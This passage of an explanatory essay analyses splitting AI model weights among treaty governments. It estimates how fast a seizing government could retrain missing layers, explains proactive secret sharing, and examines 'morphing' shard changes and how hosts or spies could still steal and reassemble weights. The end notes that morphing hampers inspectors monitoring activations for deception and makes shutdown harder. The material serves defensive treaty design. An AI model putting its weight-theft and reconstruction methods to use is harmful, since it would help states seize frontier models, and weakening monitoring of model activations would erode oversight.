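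More data helped only when the missing layer was the last one. On a smaller Llama 2, with 7 billion weights, Huang and colleagues increased the training examples from 51,000 to 500,000. The performance recovered rose from 87 to 97 percent with the last layer hidden, but stayed at about 25 percent with the first layer hidden. Hiding other layers up to about the fourteenth of the model's 32 gave similarly low results, and recovery was easier for layers after that.

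The paper supports this with a theorem about an idealized model with infinitely many layers and no feed-forward blocks. If the replaced layer is early enough, every token's list of activations ends up as a multiple of the same list, so the model can no longer tell the tokens apart. But the theorem applies to any replacement with some randomness in its weights, even one almost identical to the original, so it doesn't show how much training an occupier would need.

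The experiments don't settle this either, because they used so little training. At 200 tokens per example, 500,000 examples contain 100 million tokens, while Meta trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion. Early layers probably take more work to replace than late ones, as in A3C, but an occupier could do thousands of times as much training as Huang and colleagues did.

In a nine-country pipeline, one site holds the early layers but none of the later ones, and the other eight lack the early layers. A country that holds only the last layer, which turns activations into a score for every token, is in a weak position because the others can easily replace its part. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) describes how researchers recovered this layer from commercial models using only the models' outputs.

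Before building a split, partners can roughly estimate how well it would resist an attacker who retrains the missing layers. Huang and colleagues replaced the weights in the layers to be hidden with random numbers and measured the model's loss before any retraining. In models with more than a billion weights, a higher initial loss reliably meant that the attack recovered less. The test failed on a model with 350 million weights, and nobody has checked whether it predicts the outcome of a much more expensive attack.

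Martic and colleagues suggest designing models to be hard to complete. A computer could test many designs automatically and keep those with the highest measured hardness. But each test requires training a model and then trying to rebuild its missing part, so this would be practical only with small models, and the partners would have to hope that the results also hold for large ones.

### What a site has besides its shard

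Partners usually need the training text at several sites, and much of it comes from the public internet, so an occupier probably has most of it. The site may also hold records of what passed through it while the service was running. Its host controls the machines, so the partners can forbid such records but can't easily prevent them.

When a model is split evenly between two sites, the activations that site A sends and the tokens it gets back are the inputs and outputs of site B's half. Site A can train a replacement for that half on records of this data without running its own layers again, which roughly halves the compute per token.

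A site in the middle of a longer pipeline has access only to activations, which Long and colleagues note that every participant in such a system can observe. But the site's government also uses the service, so it can match its own prompts with the activations that arrive at the site and its own answers with those that leave. The government would then have training data for everything before and after its shard, and could train two large replacements instead of eight separate ones.

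Such records take up a lot of space, but a government could still store them. If each token has 8,000 two-byte activations, the activations for a billion tokens fill eight disks of 2 TB. At a million tokens per second, the service produces a billion tokens in 17 minutes. The text alone takes up far less space. In a year, the service would generate about as much text as is used to train a frontier model.

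Recorded answers measurably improve retraining. When Shrestha and colleagues retrained the shortened Llama on the original model's answers, it kept 91 percent of its multiple-choice performance, compared with about 66 percent when they used the answers supplied with a public dataset. The benefit of recorded activations is less clear. They provide thousands of target numbers for each token instead of a single word, which ought to speed up training. But when Huang and colleagues also trained replacements directly on the hidden layers' outputs, they recovered no more than with the answers alone. They used only 51,000 examples, though, which a busy service would produce in seconds.

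Reinforcement learning may have taken months, and judging by Rainbow's stored moves, its records would be especially valuable to an occupier. An occupier who had the successful attempts could first train the rebuilt model to imitate them, instead of waiting for it to rediscover them. The partners should therefore divide or encrypt these records as carefully as the weights.

The last site should also send back only the chosen token, because the full list of scores would be much more useful for training a replacement. The partners can delete old conversations and limit how many prompts each government sends. These measures don't prevent the host of site A from recording the activations it computes itself.

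An occupier can also start from an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. Its layers don't fit the captured shard directly, because each model represents information in its own way. But they already handle grammar, facts and programming, so training them to work with the shard may be quicker than starting from random weights. The occupier could also ignore the shard and train the open model on the recorded answers. Splitting the weights doesn't protect against that, and any customer with enough answers could do it without seizing a data center.

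### How long rebuilding takes

The time an occupier needs depends on the hardness, the length of the original training and the number of chips:

rebuilding time = hardness × original training time / share of the original computing power

Suppose the partners trained the model for 120 days and the occupier seizes half of the chips they used. With a hardness of 0.4, rebuilding takes 0.4 × 120 / 0.5 = 96 days. The table shows rebuilding times under other assumptions.

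| Situation | Hardness | Original training | Share of computing power | Rebuilding time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half of the chips seized | 0.4 | 120 days | 1/2 | 96 days |
| A ninth of the chips seized | 0.4 | 120 days | 1/9 | 432 days |
| Half seized, better retraining method | 0.05 | 120 days | 1/2 | 12 days |
| A ninth seized, better retraining method | 0.05 | 120 days | 1/9 | 54 days |
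| Half seized, longer original training | 0.4 | 300 days | 1/2 | 240 days |
| Half seized, shard worthless | 1 | 120 days | 1/2 | 240 days |
| Half seized, plus many chips of the occupier's own | 0.4 | 120 days | 2.5 | 19 days |

Dividing the chips therefore slows an occupier's effort to rebuild the model, as well as limiting how many copies it can run. A government with a ninth of the computing power needs four and a half times as long to rebuild the model as one with half. A government that seized all the chips but only one shard would need 48 days. Countries that split the weights but put most of the chips in one place lose much of the protection.

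The hardness is the least certain of the three numbers. The 0.4 figure comes from small networks with one part missing, so it may be too low for a site that lacks eight-ninths of the model, or 56 percent of it under a six-of-nine rule. It could also be far too high if the occupier has good records or a better method. Long and colleagues measured about 0.6 for shards that no longer fit together, which would make the rebuilding time 144 days.

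The share of computing power has to include every chip the occupier can use. In Forethought's plan, the US hosts half of the project's chips, but American companies have many more. If the US government could take over enough of them to reach two and a half times the computing power used in the original training, it would finish the rebuilding in less than three weeks. A smaller country might have few chips beyond those it seized, and the other countries could refuse to sell it more.

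The missing part also becomes faster to rebuild as the model ages. If the project's computing power has grown eightfold since it trained the model, an occupier who seizes half of today's chips has four times the original computing power, which cuts the rebuilding time from 96 days to 12. Improvements in training methods shorten it further. The partners can respond by training new models, since an old model is easier to rebuild but also less valuable.

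The formula leaves out some delays. The occupier's engineers may need several attempts, the seized machines may be damaged, and the partners may destroy chips or cut off spare parts. At best, the split makes the captured shard worthless, but it can't prevent a government with chips, data and skilled engineers from training a comparable model from scratch, which would take 240 days in the first example.

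### How good the rebuilt model has to be

Partial recovery is easy in image networks, but the same percentage of recovery can mean very little for a language model. An untrained model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has a loss of about 11.5. If the finished model's loss is 2, 90 percent recovery means a loss of 2.95. That is not much better than the losses of about 3.2 that Long and colleagues got with small models in the style of GPT-2, a model from 2019. The comparison is rough because the loss depends on the text. An occupier who wanted something close to the original, with a loss of 2.05, would need 99.5 percent recovery.

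The occupier's intended use of the model matters more than the model's loss. Sorting millions of intercepted messages by subject is close to a multiple-choice test, and Shrestha and colleagues' shortened models recovered most of their multiple-choice ability after a brief repair on one chip. Finding flaws in software or planning research takes long reasoning, which recovered worst. The split therefore protects best against the uses a government would most need a frontier model for, and poorly against those a cheaper model could already handle.

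Open-weight models also limit what there is to protect. Suppose they trail the partners' model by eight months, or about 240 days. An occupier who can rebuild the model in 96 days gets it 144 days before an equally good one becomes free to download. An occupier who needs 432 days would do better to wait. The delay that splitting achieves is whichever is shorter:

delay = min(rebuilding time, time until an equal open model appears)

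The partners therefore gain nothing by raising the rebuilding time from 240 days to 1,000. If open models trail by only three months, even the 96-day rebuild finishes too late to be useful. But the partners then have only three months of advantage to protect, and they must decide whether that is worth slower answers and the risk of deadlock.

A few months could still be very valuable. A model that finds software flaws lets its owner exploit them before others can repair them, and one that speeds up AI research could help its owner build a better model before the open ones catch up. The partners' lead may also be longer in some skills, particularly if they have trained the model on secret data. Their overall lead would grow if governments stopped companies from publishing the weights of advanced models.

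If the partners have divided their backups into secret shares, they can restore the lost layers within minutes and continue training on their remaining chips while the occupier rebuilds. After 96 days, the occupier would have rebuilt the model as it was on the day of the seizure, but the partners would have a newer one.

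## Collecting the missing part over time, and changing the shards to prevent it

A shard is a file, and stealing it can be far cheaper than training a replacement. In a nine-way split of a 2 TB model, each shard is about 220 GB, which fits on a portable disk. The partners might never notice the theft, because copying a shard leaves the original in place. A government that intends to break the treaty in a few years can spend those years bribing engineers and hacking data centers in the other eight countries. Once it has all eight missing shards, it can run the model on its own chips without seizing anything.

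AI companies already struggle to keep out spies. RAND, an American research institute, rates the protection of model weights on a scale of 1 to 5, and only levels 4 and 5 cover skilled hackers who work for governments. A Financial Times report from December puts OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 (summarized in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Anthropic objected that RAND had no access to its internal systems. But in its August risk report, Anthropic described sophisticated insiders and state hackers with newly discovered attack methods as "out of scope" for its safeguards, and added that no frontier developer meets that standard. AI companies have been hiring from US intelligence to counter foreign spies (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*).

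If the shards never change, a stolen shard stays useful indefinitely. Suppose a spy agency has an even chance each year of copying the shard at each of the eight foreign sites, and the thefts are independent. After three years, it has about a one in three chance of having all eight. If it had to get all eight in the same week, its chance over the three years would be less than one in a trillion.

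### Renewing secret shares

In the 1990s, cryptographers worked out how to impose such a deadline on thieves. In *Proactive Secret Sharing* (1995), Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues considered secrets that must last for years, such as medical records or the formula for Coca-Cola. A thief has five years to collect enough shares of a secret if they stay the same for that long, but only a week if the holders renew them weekly. Renewing the shares doesn't change the secret.

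In the earlier example, three sites hold a weight of 37 as the shares 82, 26 and 71, which are points on the line 37 + 45x (modulo 101). To renew the shares, the sites add a random line that is zero at x = 0, say 30x. The new line is 37 + 75x, and the new shares are 11, 86 and 60. Any two of the new shares still give 37.

A thief who took 82 from site 1 before the renewal and 86 from site 2 afterwards would calculate the weight as 82 − (86 − 82) = 78, which is wrong. The thief can't correct the mistake without knowing the slope of the added line, because the two stolen numbers fit all 101 possible weights equally well.

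The sites choose the added line jointly. Each picks a random slope for its own line and tells each other site only the line's height at that site's position. If the three slopes are 12, 50 and 69, the added line's slope is their sum, 131, which is 30 modulo 101. Site 2 receives heights of 24 and 138 from the others and has 100 from its own line. These add up to 262, which is 60 modulo 101. Adding 60 to its old share of 26 gives its new share, 86.

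The sites must erase their old shares, or a thief who breaks in later could still find a matching set of them. An attacker who controls a site during a renewal learns both its old and new shares. Herzberg and colleagues' guarantee holds only if the attacker controls fewer than half of the sites in each period, or at most four of nine. A six-of-nine rule is meant to withstand an attacker who controls five, so the founders would need a later method, such as the one for a dishonest majority in Dolev, ElDefrawy and colleagues' *Brief Announcement* (2016).

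Governments can easily renew their shares. If the nine founders store the whole 2 TB model as shares, each has to send 2 TB to each of the other eight, or 16 TB in total. At 400 gigabits per second, this takes just over five minutes.

### Changing weights that are in use

The sites need to change the weights in a way that makes old and new shards incompatible but leaves the model's answers the same. Just adding random numbers to the weights would break the running model. Long and colleagues at Pluralis developed a way to do this, which they call morphing, and presented it at NeurIPS in 2025 under the name Unextractable Protocol Models.

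Their motive was commercial. Long, who founded Pluralis, argues that unpaid volunteers will never supply enough computing power to train a frontier model. The company therefore wants to give contributors a stake in the model and pay them from what users pay for access. If one contributor could take the full weights, it could offer the model elsewhere at a lower price, and the others would earn little or nothing. Contributors also come and go, so a dishonest one could leave, rejoin under another name and receive a different stage each time until it had them all.

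Morphing works at the border between two stages. Suppose site A's last step is to multiply its activations x by a matrix V, and site B's first step is to multiply the result by a matrix U. A matrix T followed by its inverse T⁻¹ has no effect, so the sites can insert the pair between V and U:

x V U = x V (T T⁻¹) U = x (V T) (T⁻¹ U)

One site chooses a random invertible matrix T and sends it to the other. Site A replaces V with VT, site B replaces U with T⁻¹U, and both delete T. The model gives the same output as before, but the numbers sent between the sites are different.

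For example, let x = (1, 1) and write matrices with a semicolon between rows. On Monday, site A holds V = [1 2; 3 1] and site B holds U = [2 0; 1 1]. On Tuesday, the sites choose T = [0 1; −1 0], which turns any pair (a, b) into (−b, a). Site A's matrix becomes [−2 1; −1 3] and site B's becomes [−1 −1; 2 0].

| Site A's weights | Site B's weights | Activations sent | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
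| Monday | Monday | (4, 3) | (11, 3) |
| Tuesday | Tuesday | (−3, 4) | (11, 3) |
| Monday | Tuesday | (4, 3) | (2, −4) |
| Tuesday | Monday | (−3, 4) | (−2, 4) |

Shards give the correct output only when they are all from the same day. A thief who has site A's shard from March and site B's from October still lacks the product of all the T matrices the sites used in between. With 8,000 activations per token, each T has 64 million numbers.

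Skip connections in language models strengthen this protection. They carry part of the incoming list through a stage unchanged, so the stage's weights have to match both of its neighbors at once. Without them, a thief could take A and B on one date and B and C on another, then join the matching halves.

### Ten thousand changes

Long and colleagues applied 10,000 changes to two small models, Qwen 2.5 with 0.5 billion weights and Llama 3.2 with 1 billion. They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain about the next token as it would be with 20 equally likely options. After all the changes, perplexity had moved by less than 0.01.

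That result was for 32-bit numbers. With 16-bit numbers, which operators often use to save memory, rounding errors built up until the models were unusable. The researchers solved this by keeping a more precise copy of the weights on disk, applying the changes to that copy, and loading a rounded version into the chips. They also recommend choosing T from rotations and reflections, which don't stretch or shrink the numbers, so rounding errors grow only in proportion to the number of changes.

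When the partners changed their shards every 30 seconds, the Llama model took about 3 percent longer per token, and the sites would send about 0.1 percent more data. The chips needed about 10 percent more memory. At that rate, 10,000 changes take three and a half days. With one change a day, they would take 27 years, and the delay would be negligible. The researchers simulated all the sites on one machine, so the overhead on real links between countries could be different.

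Morphing also worked during training. Three versions of GPT-2 finished within 0.01 of the loss they reached without it. But the partners would have to choose a training method that is compatible with morphing. Adam, a very common method, keeps running averages of squared gradients. The sites would need the gradients' plus and minus signs to convert these averages after morphing, and squaring removes them. Long and colleagues used Muon, a newer method without this problem.

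### Joining shards that don't match

A thief with a complete set of mismatched shards could try to train them until they fit. To estimate how much computing this would take, Long and colleagues took the 1-billion-weight Llama and put a mismatch between every pair of neighboring layers. The model's perplexity rose above 60,000, about the same as with random weights. They then trained it on ordinary web text until its perplexity fell to 20, close to the original's 19. This took at least 60 percent as much computing as training a new model to the same level. Reaching a perplexity of 17 took at least 80 percent as much as training a new model to that level.

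These percentages are the completion hardness of a scrambled model, as far as anyone has measured it. At these levels, shards stolen on different dates would be almost worthless, but the evidence is limited. The baseline training used at most 20 billion tokens, and a model with a perplexity of 17 is weak by current standards. The tests didn't check whether the repaired model could reason or write programs. Like Martic and colleagues' results, they also cover only the methods that the researchers tried.

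The number of mismatches matters even more. A nine-country pipeline has only eight borders, and the eight or nine layers inside each stolen shard still fit together. Long and colleagues noticed that the best training settings were close to those for adjusting a finished model when few borders were mismatched, and closer to those for training a new model when many were. They published costs only for the model with many mismatches.

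Research on joining different networks also suggests that a few mismatches may take little compute to repair. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) describes how to connect the early layers of one network to the later layers of another by training a single simple layer between them. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) found in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* that simple linear maps between the activations of separately trained language models take little compute to learn and carry over much of what the activations represent. Two shards of the same model that differ only by a few random matrices should be easier to connect than parts of two different models.

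A split with one or two borders may therefore gain very little from morphing. With eight borders, repairing the mismatches could take anywhere from a small adjustment to the 60 percent of the original training computation that Long and colleagues measured. The partners could test this on a smaller model before they sign anything. If the repair took 5 percent instead of 60, an occupier with half of the original computing power would need 12 days instead of 144.

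There seems to be no published attack on morphing itself, but researchers have broken several related schemes. These schemes protect a company's model on a customer's device by disguising the weights before an untrusted chip uses them. One of these, ArrowCloak (2025), came with a mathematical argument that recovering the weights was hard. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues showed in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (August 2026) that the argument was flawed, and they recovered working models. On tasks such as classifying text and pictures, the recovered models agreed with the originals on 94 to 99.5 percent of inputs.

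A month later, *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) identifies a weakness that ArrowCloak shares with several other schemes. It assumes an attacker who records the disguised weights each time the owner changes the disguise, much as a host could save every version of its shard. The paper proposes a stronger disguise but doesn't claim that it will withstand new attacks.

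Both attacks start from the public model that the company adapted to make its own. A model that the partners trained from scratch isn't based on a public one, so the attacks don't carry over directly, but an old checkpoint that leaked in full might serve the same purpose. Morphing is also meant to do less than these schemes, since it doesn't hide a shard's weights from the site that holds it. Still, ArrowCloak was broken quickly, which is a reason not to base a treaty on a method tested mainly by its inventors.

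### A partner that never leaves

Long and colleagues designed morphing for a large, mostly honest group of participants in which an attacker controls at most about 1 percent of the computers. The system randomly assigns computers to stages without telling them which stage they have, and makes newcomers wait for two changes before they join.

The chance of collecting every stage depends on the attacker's fraction of the computers (p), the number of copies of each stage (r), the number of stages (s) and the number of periods between changes (t). Without morphing, it is

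(1 − (1 − p)ʳᵗ)ˢ

With morphing, the stolen stages have to come from three consecutive periods, because participants see the random matrices at their own borders and can use them to convert a shard by one period. The chance is then about

(t − 2) × (1 − (1 − p)³ʳ)ˢ

Suppose a model has ten stages with five copies each, and the system reassigns all computers every 30 seconds. Without morphing, an attacker with 1 percent of the computers would have a 94 percent chance of collecting every stage within 50 minutes. With morphing, the chance would be about 0.3 percent over a year. But even with morphing, an attacker with 10 percent of the computers would have a one in ten chance in any three consecutive 30-second periods, and would probably have the whole model within 15 minutes.

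Governments in a treaty don't fit these assumptions. Each knows which stage it holds, keeps it for years and may control a ninth or even half of the computing power. Long and colleagues also consider a model safe from most attackers if rebuilding it takes more than a tenth of the computation used to train it. If the original training took 120 days, a government with half of the computing power used for it could do a tenth of that computation in 24 days.

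A permanent host can also save every version of its own shard. If it steals a neighbor's shard from March, that shard will fit its own saved version from March. The host can undo later changes at its own borders too. Deleting T wouldn't prevent this, since the host can calculate T by comparing its weights before and after a change.

When a model is split between two countries, morphing therefore protects neither from the other. With three countries, the protection depends on their order in the pipeline. If the model runs through Virginia, Dublin and Tokyo, an Irish government holding the middle stage could steal Virginia's shard in the spring and Tokyo's in the autumn, and fit both to its own. In a nine-country pipeline, a host in the middle can undo the changes at two of the eight borders but would still have to repair the other six.

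Governments also use the service, which weakens another of the method's defenses. Records of how the model processed the same text before and after a change can reveal the change. Long and colleagues consider this impractical because the system sends random inputs through the stages and would detect faked activations, but a member government can submit the same ordinary prompt as often as it likes.

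### Which thefts it stops

Morphing is most useful against thefts that happen far apart, both in time and along the pipeline.

| Theft | Does morphing help? |
| --- | --- |
| An outside spy agency copies one shard in March and the others over the following year | Yes, if repairing the mismatches is expensive |
| A thief finds old disks that several countries should have erased | Only if the disks are from different dates |
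| A host steals the shard of a neighboring stage | No, because it has its own shard from the same date |
| A malicious software update copies all nine shards at once | No |
| An army seizes several sites on the same night | No |

The agency in the first row could place an agent at every site, wait until all the agents were ready, and have them copy the shards on the same day. The copies could leave the buildings weeks later. Thefts that share a cause are not independent, so the one-in-a-trillion figure doesn't apply to them. A partner that shares suppliers, engineers and secrets with the other eight has more opportunities for such thefts than an outsider.

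More frequent changes make a coordinated theft harder. Filling a portable disk with 220 GB at 1 GB per second takes almost four minutes. If the shards changed every 30 seconds, the agent would get a mixture of about eight versions, unless the site had faster storage to save a complete copy first. The extra delay would still be small.

Changing the shards also complicates the backups that the partners need in case of accidents such as fires. A backup of Germany's shard from last week won't work with the other eight shards today, so all nine countries have to renew their backups together and erase the old ones. With daily changes, each site would send the others about 1.8 TB of new backup shares a day. This takes 36 seconds at 400 gigabits per second, so the backups couldn't keep up with changes every 30 seconds. The countries could instead keep one set of backups from a single date and restart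 the whole model from it after a fire. Thieves could then collect that set's shares for as long as the set existed, unless the countries renewed the shares too.

Changing the shards also makes them harder to check. The partners can't compare a shard with a digital fingerprint agreed in advance, because each change alters the fingerprint. A country could tamper with its layers during a change, and the others would have to detect it from the model's behavior. The activations that cross each border would also be different after every change, so inspectors who look for signs of deception in them would have to adjust their tools each time or work inside the stages. Long and colleagues acknowledge that a model nobody can extract is harder to evaluate for safety and harder to shut down. They suggest that a varied group of participants monitor it together, but here the participants would be governments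 that don't trust one another.
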